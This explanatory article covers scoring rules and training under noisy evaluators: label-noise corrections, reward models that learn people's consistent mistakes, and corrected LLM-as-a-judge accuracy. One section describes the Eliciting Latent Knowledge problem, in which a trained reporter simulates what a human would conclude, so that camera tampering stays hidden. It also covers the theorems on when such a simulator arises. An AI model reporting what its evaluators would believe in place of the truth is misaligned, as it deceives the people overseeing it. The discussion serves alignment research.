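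Such disputes are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA, and finds that trading usually continues after a dispute begins. Some traders can also vote on the ruling. In a random sample of 50 markets settled by a UMA vote, Devor found 36 in which voters had active bets on the question, and in every case they voted in line with their bets. UMA's founder replied that these votes had not changed any outcome.

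### Labellers who share a mistake, and labellers who disagree

Suppose 70% of the people who label a data set think a spider is an insect. If each example gets one label from a randomly chosen person, the best report for "insect" is 0.7. If a large panel votes on each example, the best report is close to 1. The correct answer is 0, and collecting more labels doesn't bring the best report closer to it under either procedure.

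Other questions have no single right answer, so people disagree about them, and the natural forecast is the split of opinion. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when engineers adjust a model's confidence to match majority votes instead. The usual adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident.

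Their simplest demonstration used artificial data with three clusters of points. Annotators agreed on two of the clusters but split 70 to 30 on the middle one, so its majority label was always the same. The researchers measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often its top answer is right. Temperature scaling reduced this error from 3.25% to 1.11% when the majority label counted as right. When the right answer was instead drawn at random from the annotators' opinions, the error rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the model more confident about the cluster that divided the annotators.

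They then used two collections of real human judgements. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs, marking whether one sentence follows from the other. The table gives the calibration error against randomly drawn human labels for one model on each collection. Dirichlet calibration is a more flexible adjustment than temperature scaling, with many more free parameters.

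| | Fitted to majority votes | Fitted to the split of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, temperature scaling | 4.29% | 1.51% |
| Photographs, Dirichlet calibration | 4.46% | 1.25% |
| Sentence pairs, temperature scaling | 10.55% | 3.22% |
| Sentence pairs, Dirichlet calibration | 11.55% | 2.57% |

The more flexible method did slightly worse than temperature scaling when fitted to majority votes and better when fitted to the split of opinion, so a lack of flexibility wasn't the problem. Majority votes are a different target from the split of opinion. If each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing "cat", the majority of a panel of 51 will choose "cat" more than 99% of the time, and a strictly proper penalty correctly favors a report above 0.99. That report is a good forecast of the panel's vote, but it is overconfident about what the next person will say.

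The remedy needs few labels. Temperature scaling with one randomly chosen annotation per photograph had an error of 1.45%, about the same as with all 51, because a proper penalty recovers the split among annotators from single draws when there are enough examples. Even without individual annotations, softening the majority labels by the model's average uncertainty cut the error to 1.57% on the photographs and 4.16% on the sentence pairs.

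Tao and colleagues treat disagreement as part of the task rather than as noise to correct, and their examples include skin lesions. (Their medical tests used synthetic annotations.) But a biopsy can usually settle whether a lesion is malignant, so predicting the share of dermatologists who would call it malignant is another case of forecasting the evaluator. That share may be far from the probability of cancer.

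### Reward models learn what people choose

Developers of chatbots often have people compare pairs of answers, then fit a reward model to their choices. The usual version gives each answer a number R and predicts that people will choose answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)). Developers fit the numbers by minimising the log penalty on the recorded choices. As that penalty is strictly proper, the best prediction is the share q of people who really do choose A, which means that

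R_A − R_B = log(q/(1 − q))

Suppose 70% of people choose a fluent answer with a factual error over a clumsy but correct one. The best reward model scores the wrong answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and a million more comparisons would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. The model accurately predicts people's choices, which is all its training measured.

Random errors do less harm than consistent ones. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time, a true 70% preference shows up as 66%, and the gap in reward shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66 without changing sign. A shared taste for fluency can change the sign, because it favors fluent answers every time.

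The reward model is the forecaster in this step and the evaluator in the next, when developers train a chatbot to earn high rewards. Any mistake that people make consistently enough for the reward model to learn then becomes part of the chatbot's goal.

### Saying what is true, or what a person would believe

People may also be unable to check a model's knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, computes what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another model, fitted to human judgements, selects the predicted videos that look good to people. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce a reassuring video. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent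 the tampering.

The proposal is to add a "reporter" that draws on the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be confident of the answers. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms;
- a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the same video and actions.

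The direct translator reports what is true according to the predictor, and the human simulator reports what the evaluator will say. The two reporters give identical answers on scenes that people judge correctly, so any scoring rule gives them the same training penalty there. If people make mistakes in the training data, the simulator copies those mistakes and gets the better score. Once the system can tamper in ways nobody can see, the simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

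The argument doesn't show that training will produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already understands the scene, but they object that nothing in the training guarantees this. They welcome extra cameras and more attentive judges but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat those too.

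The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other researchers to propose solutions. *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case, with a counterexample to every strategy ARC had considered, but allowed that such situations might never arise in practice. Some proposals tried to detect a simulator by checking whether it helped predict people on other tasks. ARC's *ELK prize results* gave the counterexample of a simulator so obfuscated that it would not help on those tasks. ARC had itself suggested penalising reporters that are consistent with many different predictors, and its counterexample was a reporter that first tests whether the predictor works as expected. These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably would, so a method that falls short of this demanding standard might still work on most real models.

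Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a model robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every variation of its environment. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model simulates the evaluator, because an honest one would lose reward on those mistakes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour one robustly capable model over another may produce a simulator. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set as working or broken. A model trained on those labels could learn to detect bugs, or to detect only the bugs the engineer would notice, and the two would differ only on programs with bugs the engineer would miss.

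The second theorem leaves some room for solutions. Its conclusion is qualified by "may", and it covers only methods that are indifferent between models with equally good behaviour. A method that inspects a model's internal workings, or otherwise favours translators, could fall outside its scope. The theorems also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address the problem of translating between different concepts.

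*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls the gap between the two reporters empirical rather than purely theoretical, citing findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct and that researchers can recover information about truth from a model's internal activity without labels. These findings are good evidence that models know more than they reliably express, but they don't show which reporter a given kind of training will produce. The paper's approach is to train a model on judgements of varying quality, tell it how good the oversight is each time, and then ask it to answer as if to an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator supplied any of the training judgements, so the approach depends on the model extrapolating towards the truth rather than towards a more careful version of the same mistakes.

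## How can a score be corrected when the error rates are known?

When an evaluator makes random errors at known rates, the distortion in the score is also known and can be undone. The backward correction changes the penalty, while the forward correction changes the report before scoring it. Both make the true probability the best report again, but only the backward correction also restores the score itself.

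### The backward correction

In the running example, with e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, the evaluator behaves as if it recorded the truth 70% of the time and otherwise spun a wheel that lands on "yes" one time in three. Write S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) for the penalties on a report r when the outcome is "yes" and "no". If the true outcome is y, the expected penalty against the record is

J·S(r, y) + e0·S(r, 1) + e1·S(r, 0)

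The last two terms are the wheel's contribution. They depend on the report and the error rates but not on what happened, so the scorer can calculate them exactly. The backward correction subtracts them from the recorded penalty and divides the result by J. For a recorded "yes", the corrected penalty is

[(1 − e0)·S(r, 1) − e1·S(r, 0)] / J

and for a recorded "no" it is

[(1 − e1)·S(r, 0) − e0·S(r, 1)] / J

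Suppose an evaluator copies the true outcome 70% of the time and otherwise ignores it, recording "yes" 10% of the time and "no" 20%. Under the Brier penalty, a report of 0.9 is ordinarily penalized 0.01 for a "yes" and 0.81 for a "no", so the random records contribute 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.163. The corrected penalties are (0.01 − 0.163)/0.7 = −0.219 for a "yes" and (0.81 − 0.163)/0.7 = 0.924 for a "no". If the event happened, the evaluator records "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, so the corrected penalty averages 0.01. If it didn't happen, the corrected penalty averages 0.81. Both averages equal the penalties against the true outcome, so honesty is optimal under any strictly proper rule.

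A forecaster who says 0.9 and is right still receives a penalty of 0.924 whenever the evaluator wrongly records "no". The negative penalty (−0.219) they receive when the evaluator correctly records "yes" makes up for this.

The correction is right on average but makes individual scores noisier. When the event happens, the true penalty for a report of 0.9 is always 0.01, while the corrected penalty has a standard deviation of 0.46. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give the variance for a fixed report as

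q(1 − q)·(S(r, 1) − S(r, 0))² / J²

where q is the probability of a recorded "yes". For an event with a true probability of 0.9 and an honest report, the standard deviation is 0.24 against the truth and 0.51 after correction. A tournament would need about 4.5 times as many questions to measure the average penalty equally well. If both error rates were 0.4, so that J = 0.2, it would need 68 times as many. When J = 0 there is nothing to recover, and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

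### The forward correction

The best report against an uncorrected record is q = e0 + J·p. The forward correction does this conversion on the forecaster's behalf. The forecaster reports r, and the scorer computes

S(e0 + J·r, z)

Since S is strictly proper, the expected penalty is lowest only when e0 + J·r equals e0 + J·p, which means r = p unless J is zero.

A report of 0.9 becomes 0.73 before scoring, so its Brier penalty is 0.073 for a recorded "yes" and 0.533 for a recorded "no". Neither penalty is negative, and the two are closer together than the backward penalties. But they average 0.165 when the event happens and 0.487 when it doesn't, instead of the 0.01 and 0.81 that the original report would receive if outcomes were recorded without error.

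Under the Brier penalty the two corrections have more in common than these numbers suggest. Let ŷ = (z − e0)/J, which is 1.286 for a recorded "yes" and −0.143 for a recorded "no". These impossible-looking outcomes average 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. A little algebra gives

forward penalty = J²(r − ŷ)²

backward penalty = (r − ŷ)² + ŷ(1 − ŷ)

The term ŷ(1 − ŷ) doesn't depend on the report. If forecasters answer the same questions and the error rates never change, the two corrections therefore rank them identically.

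The rankings can differ when some questions have better records than others, because the forward penalty gives each question a weight of J². Suppose half the questions have J = 0.7 and half have J = 0.2. Ann's reports are off by 0.2 on the questions with J = 0.7, Bob's are off by 0.3 on those with J = 0.2, and both are otherwise perfect. On the questions they get wrong, Ann's true extra penalty is 0.04 and Bob's is 0.09, so Ann is the better forecaster. The forward correction shrinks these penalties to 0.020 and 0.004, which ranks Bob ahead of Ann.

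With the log penalty, the forward correction can change the order in which reports rank, even if the error rates are constant. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.154 higher for a report of 0.9 than for an honest one, and 0.127 higher for a report of 0.45. After the forward correction in the running example, these differences become 0.046 and 0.062, so the worse report looks better. A tournament that awards prizes for accuracy should therefore use the backward correction, provided it has enough questions to average out the added noise.

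### Many classes, and what happens in training

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, named the two corrections and extended them to any number of classes. In their error matrix T, the entry T_ij is the probability that true class i is recorded as class j. The backward correction multiplies the inverse of T by the list of penalties the report would get under each true class. The forward correction replaces the reported probabilities r_i with the probabilities of each recorded class, where class j gets the sum of r_i·T_ij over all true classes i.

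Liu and colleagues work through a case with three classes in which the evaluator is right half the time and picks each wrong class a quarter of the time. The inverse of T has 3 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so when the evaluator records class A, the backward penalty is

3·S(r, A) − S(r, B) − S(r, C)

For a report of 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C, Brier's original penalty, summed over the classes, is 0.06 if A is true and 1.46 if B or C is true. The corrected penalties are −2.74 for a recorded A and 2.86 for a recorded B or C. When A is true, they average 0.06, as they should, but a single question provides very little information. The forward correction instead converts the report to 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 before scoring it.

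Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections by deliberately corrupting training labels and measuring accuracy on the standard test sets. They gave some examples the label of a similar class, such as labelling some handwritten twos as sevens. The table gives the results for the log penalty when they knew the true error matrix.

| Task and share of labels changed in the affected classes | Clean labels | No correction | Backward | Forward |
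|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 60% | 97.9% | 53.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| Film reviews, 40% of one class and 5% of the other | 86.7% | 58.1% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Photographs in 100 classes, 20% | 68.5% | 63.5% | 53.8% | 68.1% |
| Photographs in 100 classes, 60% | 68.5% | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% |

The forward correction nearly restored the clean result on digits and photographs. The backward correction did slightly better on film reviews, where there are only two classes, but on photographs with 20% noise it was worse than no correction. (The photograph results come from single runs.)

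With unlimited data, both corrections lead to the right model, so Patrini and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the optimisation. Inverting T can produce weights of very different sizes, which makes learning harder. They suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which keeps the weights smaller but leaves some of the bias.

The backward correction causes another difficulty with the two-class log penalty. Let t be the model's raw score, the logarithm of r/(1 − r). For a recorded "yes", the corrected penalty is the ordinary log penalty minus (e1/J)·t. This falls without limit as the model grows more confident in "yes", so a network that can memorise individual labels can keep lowering its training penalty indefinitely. By contrast, the forward log penalty in the running example always stays between 0.11 and 2.30.

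The backward correction is safer with simple models. It goes back to *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), in which Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved that it is unbiased for any bounded penalty when J is positive. Liu and colleagues extended the proof to negative J. Natarajan and colleagues also showed that a convex penalty stays convex after correction if its curvature in t is the same for both labels. The log penalty meets this condition because the correction only adds a straight line to it, so an optimiser training a linear model on the corrected penalty cannot get stuck in a false minimum. But the part of their error bound that depends on model complexity grows as 1/J, so noisier labels call for more data or a simpler model.

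### From training losses to forecasters' pay

Liu and Chen brought the backward correction from machine learning to the scoring of people, and Liu and colleagues developed it further. They call a scoring rule a surrogate if its expected score against the noisy outcome is a strictly increasing function of some strictly proper rule's expected score against the truth. The same function must apply to every report and every true probability. The backward correction qualifies because the two expected scores are equal, but the forward correction of the log penalty doesn't, as the reversal between 0.9 and 0.45 shows.

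They describe surrogate scoring rules as a special class of proxy scoring rules, which score a forecast against a stand-in for the outcome. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) introduced proxy scoring rules so that forecasters could get a score immediately instead of waiting for the event. Under a squared penalty, the best report is the average value of the proxy, so the rule rewards honesty if the proxy is right on average. The number ŷ is such a proxy, made from a noisy record.

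A good proxy can even be less noisy than the event. If a proxy always equals the true probability of 0.9, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.9 always has a penalty of 0, whereas scoring against the event itself would give 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't. This may help explain why Witkowski and colleagues found, on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, that proxy scoring was competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions.

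Finding an unbiased proxy is the hard part. According to Liu and colleagues, Witkowski and colleagues recommend an "extremized" average forecast when no unbiased proxy is known. This replaces the average m with m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), so an average of 0.7 becomes 0.845. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecaster scored against that proxy does best by reporting 0.845.

The same arithmetic can also make betting riskier on purpose. In a common kind of betting pool, participants stake money on their forecasts, and those with worse scores pay those with better ones. Even in the worst case, a participant usually loses only a small part of the stake. In *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2019) randomly flip the outcome separately for each participant, score each forecast against the flipped outcome and apply the backward correction. This increases the possible wins and losses without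 changing anyone's expected payoff.

Corrected scores can be so large that a person loses more than they staked. Suppose two people each stake 1, one reports 1 and the other reports 0, and both flipping rates are 0.4. If both flipped outcomes are "no", the corrected Brier scores, written as rewards, are −2 and 3. The payoff formula halves the difference, so the first person loses 2.5 on a stake of 1. Chen and colleagues give the loss as 5, which is the limit for someone whose stake is a tiny part of a large pool. They choose the flipping rates after seeing the reports and stakes, so that nobody can lose more than they staked.

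An organiser who has only a noisy record of the event cannot choose the error rates. In this case, Chen and colleagues divide all payoffs by the largest possible loss per unit staked. This does not change the best report, but when both error rates are 0.4, it cuts the reward for accuracy to a fifth.

### When a forecaster should believe the correction

A corrected score rewards honesty only if the forecaster accepts the stated error rates. If a forecaster expects the record to show "yes" with probability q′, the best report under either correction is (q′ − e0)/J, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. In the running example, someone who believes that the event has probability 0.7 and that the record is never wrong has q′ = 0.7, so their best report is 0.857. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that participants trust the organiser to know the rates, though the organiser could still be wrong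 about them.

Liu and colleagues also require the evaluator's errors to be independent of the forecaster's private information once the true outcome is fixed. The blurred scans break this condition, because the radiologist misses 60% of the tumours on them and only 5% on sharp ones. If half of all tumours are on blurred scans, the average rates are e0 = 0.05 and e1 = 0.325. A forecaster who can see which scans are blurred has these best reports after a correction based on the averages:

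| | Sharp scan | Blurred scan |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of a tumour | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Best report without correction | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Best report with average rates | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The correction raises both reports but leaves them in the wrong order. Using separate error rates for sharp and blurred scans would fix this, but the scorer would have to know which scans are blurred and how often the radiologist errs on each kind.

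Finally, the forecaster must care only about the average score. The two corrected Brier penalties for a report r differ by |2r − 1|/J, which is zero at r = 0.5 and grows as r approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster who dislikes risk therefore has a reason to report a probability closer to 0.5 than the one they believe, and the reason is stronger when J is small.

### Methods that need less knowledge

Several methods avoid using the two error rates, but most of them recover less than the true probability.

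Natarajan and colleagues found that someone who only wants the most likely class needs just one number, a = (1 − e1 + e0)/2. They weight a missed "yes" by 1 − a and a false alarm by a. The expected weighted error on the recorded labels is then J/2 times the true error rate plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both. In the running example a is 0.45, the cut-off on q that corresponds to a true probability of 0.5. An engineer who doesn't know the error rates can try different values of a on held-out data.

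If the two error rates are equal, a symmetric loss can be used without knowing them. A loss is symmetric if S(r, 1) + S(r, 0) equals a constant K for every report r. The wheel's contribution is then e·K whatever the report, where e is the common error rate, so it doesn't need to be subtracted. One example is the absolute error |r − y|, which isn't proper. It is called the sigmoid loss when r is the sigmoid of a raw score.

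Symmetric losses still suit anyone who only wants a good AUC or a low balanced error when the error rates are unequal. These losses significantly outperformed many well-known alternatives on corrupted labels in experiments by Charoenphakdee and colleagues. But a symmetric loss can't be both convex and non-negative, which makes training harder, and it is a poor choice for a system that must decide when not to answer.

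*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) uses the data to estimate and remove the terms that label noise adds to the expected penalty regardless of the true label. It subtracts from each example's penalty the penalty for a randomly chosen report scored against the recorded label of another randomly chosen example. Both penalties contain the same noise terms, so these cancel on average. The result is J times the peer loss on clean labels, where J is one minus the sum of the two error rates. The same reports therefore minimize both losses whenever J is positive.

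The subtraction also removes the incentive to report a probability. If a share b of all cases are truly "yes", the expected peer loss for a case with probability p is proportional to

(p − b)·(S(r, 1) − S(r, 0))

The best report is therefore 1 if p is above b and 0 if it is below. When half of all cases are "yes", this gives the best possible classifier. But when only 10% are, the basic version classifies a case with a true probability of 0.3 as "yes". Liu and Guo prove that the method finds an optimal or near-optimal classifier under mild conditions. Finding such a classifier is a weaker goal than recovering p.

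The α-loss of Sypherd and colleagues does aim at the probability. It has an adjustable number α, and its penalty for a "yes" is

(α/(α − 1))·(1 − r^((α−1)/α))

with 1 − r in place of r for a "no". At α = 1 it becomes the log penalty, and as α grows it approaches the absolute error. For positive α, the best report is

q^α / (q^α + (1 − q)^α)

so values above 1 push reports away from 0.5, while label noise with equal error rates pulls them towards it. Sypherd and colleagues call the loss "twist-proper" because some α, possibly negative, can undo any given change from p to q. But the right α varies from case to case, as the table shows for an evaluator that flips 20% of labels in both directions.

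| True probability | Best report, log penalty | Best report, α = 2 | α that recovers the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 3.4 |

An α of 2 improves all three reports but makes none of them exact. An α of 4 would overshoot, turning a true 0.9 into 0.985. Sypherd and colleagues prove that when the error rates are equal and below one half, some fixed α above 1 brings the reports closer to the truth on average, measured by relative entropy, than the log penalty does. Their proof doesn't give the value of α, but they cite earlier work in which researchers usually searched between 1.1 and 8.

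In their experiments, a boosting algorithm using the α-loss was generally more robust to flipped labels than two standard boosting programs, AdaBoost and XGBoost. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the programs differed in more than the loss, and the comparison measured classification accuracy rather than how well the reports matched the true probabilities. When the error rates are unequal, one α may not suit even two similar probabilities. In the running example, a true 0.7 needs an α of 2.3, but a true 0.55, which the evaluator's errors lower to 0.485, below 0.5, needs an α of −3.3.

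## Where do the error rates come from, and what if they are wrong?

Anyone who corrects a score has to assume some error rates, and the assumed rates may differ from the real ones. Call the assumed rates e0′ and e1′, and let J′ = 1 − e0′ − e1′. An event with probability p really enters the record as "yes" with probability e0 + J·p, and the best report under either correction converts this back using the assumed rates:

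r = (e0 + J·p − e0′)/J′

If the formula gives a number above 1 or below 0, the best report is 1 or 0.

In the running example, the real error rates are 0.1 and 0.2, so a true probability of 0.9 appears in the record as 0.73. The table shows the best reports for three events under different assumed error rates.

| Assumed e0′ and e1′ | True 0.9 | True 0.5 | True 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
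| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.756 | 0.444 | 0.211 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 |

In the last row, the formula gives 1.075 for a true probability of 0.9, so the correction rewards reporting certainty about an event that fails to happen one time in ten. With the backward log penalty, the expected score improves without limit as the report approaches 1.

Overstating the noise is harder to correct later than understating it. With assumed error rates of 0.05 and 0.05, different probabilities still get different reports, so a reader who later learns the real rates can recover the original probabilities. With assumed rates of 0.25 and 0.25, every event with a probability above about 0.93 gets a report of 1 and every event below about 0.21 gets a 0, so even a reader who learns the real rates can't distinguish the events within each group.

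When d is small, overstating e1 by d raises the best report by about r·d/J, and overstating e0 by d lowers it by about (1 − r)·d/J. The false-negative rate therefore matters most for likely events and the false-positive rate for unlikely ones. Both shifts are larger when the evaluator is poor, because J is smaller. If the real rates are both 0.4, assuming 0.41 for e1 moves the best report for a true probability of 0.9 to 0.95.

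### Why the records can't settle it

If an event is recorded as "yes" 73% of the time, its true probability could be 0.9 with the evaluator from the running example. It could just as well be 0.73 with a perfect evaluator, or 1 with an evaluator who misses 27% of true "yes" cases.

Having many different cases narrows the range of possible error rates but does not identify them. Suppose the true probabilities in a data set run from 0.2 to 0.9, and the recorded ones run from 0.24 to 0.73. Any false-positive rate up to 0.24, combined with any false-negative rate up to 0.27, can reproduce the recorded probabilities exactly, because each pair of rates implies a different set of true probabilities. More data would give more precise estimates of the 0.24 and the 0.73 but would not show which pair is correct, so the rates have to come from an extra assumption or additional information.

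### Cases whose class is certain

One such assumption is that the data include anchor points, which are cases that are certainly "yes" or certainly "no", with some of each. The evaluator records a certain "yes" as "yes" with probability 1 − e1, and a certain "no" as "yes" with probability e0. The highest and lowest probabilities of a recorded "yes" therefore give both rates.

Patrini and colleagues extended this idea to many classes, using a method that doesn't require anyone to check labels. They first train a network on the noisy labels without correction. For each class, they find the example for which the network predicts that label with the highest probability, and use the network's predicted probabilities for that example as the class's row of the error matrix.

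The method overstates the noise if no case is certain. In the data set above, it would estimate error rates of 0.24 and 0.27, and the correction would then reward a report of 1 for the events with a true probability of 0.9. The network must also predict the recorded labels accurately. If it has memorised some of them, its highest probabilities will be too close to 1 and the estimated error rates will be too low.

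In the experiments with deliberately corrupted labels, the estimated matrix often gave much lower accuracy than the true one. With 60% of labels changed in the affected classes, the forward correction's accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.3% with the true matrix and 64.9% with the estimated one, compared with 53.0% without a correction. On photographs in 100 classes, it was 68.4% with the true matrix and 15.9% with the estimated one, slightly below the uncorrected 17.1%. Patrini and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few images per class. At 20% noise on the same photographs, the estimated matrix gave 64.2%, just above the uncorrected 63.5%.

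Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, uses a method by Li and colleagues that doesn't look for anchor points explicitly. It learns the matrix together with the network and favours matrices with a small determinant. With two classes the determinant is J, so the method favours the largest error rates consistent with the records. These rates are correct only if the data contain nearly certain cases of both classes.

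### Several labels for the same case

Repeated labels can reveal the error rates even if no case's true label is known for certain. One labeller's records give one number, the share of "yes" labels, but there are three unknowns: the labeller's two error rates and the true share of "yes" cases. Two labellers give three numbers (how often both say "yes", only the first does, and only the second does) for five unknowns, because each labeller adds two error rates. Three labellers give seven numbers for seven unknowns, and the equations have a solution if the labellers err independently and each has a nonzero J.

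This is the Dawid–Skene model, from 1979. The information comes from the covariance between two labellers' answers, which measures how strongly they move together. It equals J₁·J₂·π(1 − π), where π is the true share of "yes" cases. If the first labeller's answers have a higher covariance with each of the other two labellers' answers than those two have with each other, the first labeller must have the highest J.

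*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) also uses an older result by Hui and Walter that needs only two labellers. Their method splits the cases into two groups with different shares of true "yes" cases, for example by whether a model scores them high or low. If the labellers' error rates are the same in both groups, the records provide six numbers to solve for six unknowns. With either method, we still have to assume that some labeller is better than chance, because swapping "yes" and "no" throughout would explain the records equally well.

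The estimated error rates are reliable only if the labellers make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of all cases are truly "yes", and three labellers who learned from the same faulty manual all mislabel the same fifth of those "yes" cases as "no". All three then label the same 40% of cases "yes" and the rest "no". The model estimates that all three have error rates of zero and that 40% of cases are "yes". A correction based on these estimates changes nothing, and adding more labellers with the same training makes the wrong estimates look more certain. If labellers share only some of their mistakes, the model will usually still underestimate the error rates.

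When each case has only one label, error rates can be estimated by using similar cases in place of repeated labels. For example, the labels on three nearly identical photographs of the same kind of animal can be treated as three labels on one photograph. The estimate can be wrong if the similar cases belong to different classes, because correct differences between their labels then count as noise. It can also be wrong if the evaluator makes the same mistake on all of them, which is likely when they share the cause of the mistake, such as a blurred scan.

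### A sample of checked labels

The most direct way to estimate the error rates is to have someone reliable check a sample. The share of true "yes" cases recorded as "no" estimates e1, and the share of true "no" cases recorded as "yes" estimates e0. With 100 true "yes" cases and a real e1 of 0.2, the estimate has a standard error of 0.04. An error of that size can move the best report by about 0.05 when the true probability is 0.9. The estimate will also be wrong if the sample is easier or harder than the other cases, or if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes as the evaluator.

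Checked labels may be more useful as training data than as a source of error rates. Patrini and colleagues used a million clothing photographs with noisy labels and 50,000 with checked ones. When they trained on the noisy labels, the forward correction, with error rates taken from the checked labels, raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 checked photographs alone gave 75.2%. Training on the noisy labels with the correction and then on the checked ones gave the best result, 80.4%.

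### When the right matrix isn't enough

Even with exact error rates, the forward correction guarantees the right model only with unlimited data. In Toner and Storkey's example, 40% of labels are flipped, and a model that knows the true classes gets an average log penalty of at least 0.673. A network that memorises the labels can reach zero. The forward correction lowers each memorised report of 1 to 0.6 before scoring it, but this raises the network's penalty only to −log 0.6 = 0.511, which is still better than 0.673.

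Their remedy is to keep the training penalty from falling below a floor B by minimising |average penalty − B|. When a batch's average penalty drops below B, the next training step pushes it back up. They calculate B from the average noise rate alone, assuming that the input determines the true class and that every wrong label is equally likely. This kind of noise has the highest floor for a given noise rate, so B should not be too low.

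Adding the floor improved accuracy in 82% of the comparisons. On photographs in ten classes with 40% noise, it raised the accuracy of the forward correction from 75.1% to 82.2%. But when some wrong labels are more likely than others, the floor can be too high, which keeps the model from learning all it could. On two data sets with such noise, adding the floor to the uncorrected log penalty made the results worse. The method is also poorly suited to medical diagnosis, where the input often leaves the true class uncertain.

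### Measuring accuracy with a fallible judge

The same algebra can estimate how often something is true without rewarding anybody. If a share π of cases are truly "yes", the evaluator records a share q = e0 + J·π, and therefore

π = (q − e0)/J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, published in 1978 and long used to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. In one of their examples, a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, so J = 0.6. If it passes 60% of one chatbot's answers and 66% of another's, their estimated accuracies are (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 50% and (0.66 − 0.30)/0.6 = 60%. The raw scores overstate both accuracies and shrink the gap between them from 10 points to 6.

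The error rates again come from checked answers, and the number of those answers limits the precision of the corrected estimate. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers checked, the 50% estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, no matter how many answers the judge grades. If people instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers from the first chatbot, they would measure its accuracy to within about 7 points without the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15% for the corrected estimate to beat using the same number of human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

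Prediction-powered inference needs no error rates. It takes the judge's average score and subtracts the average amount by which the judge was too generous on the checked answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. But how generous a judge is on average depends on how many answers are right. The judge above is 10 points too generous to a chatbot with 50% accuracy but exactly right on average for one with 75%. Checked answers from one chatbot would therefore give the wrong adjustment for the other, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be correct if the judge's error rates were the same for both.

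The error rates often differ between the models being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J separately for two models that answered the same exam questions.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
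| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, using the same error rates for both models could reverse their order and produce a confidence interval that excluded the true order. The bias grows in proportion to 1/J, so Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. Checking each model loses part of the saving that made a shared correction attractive.

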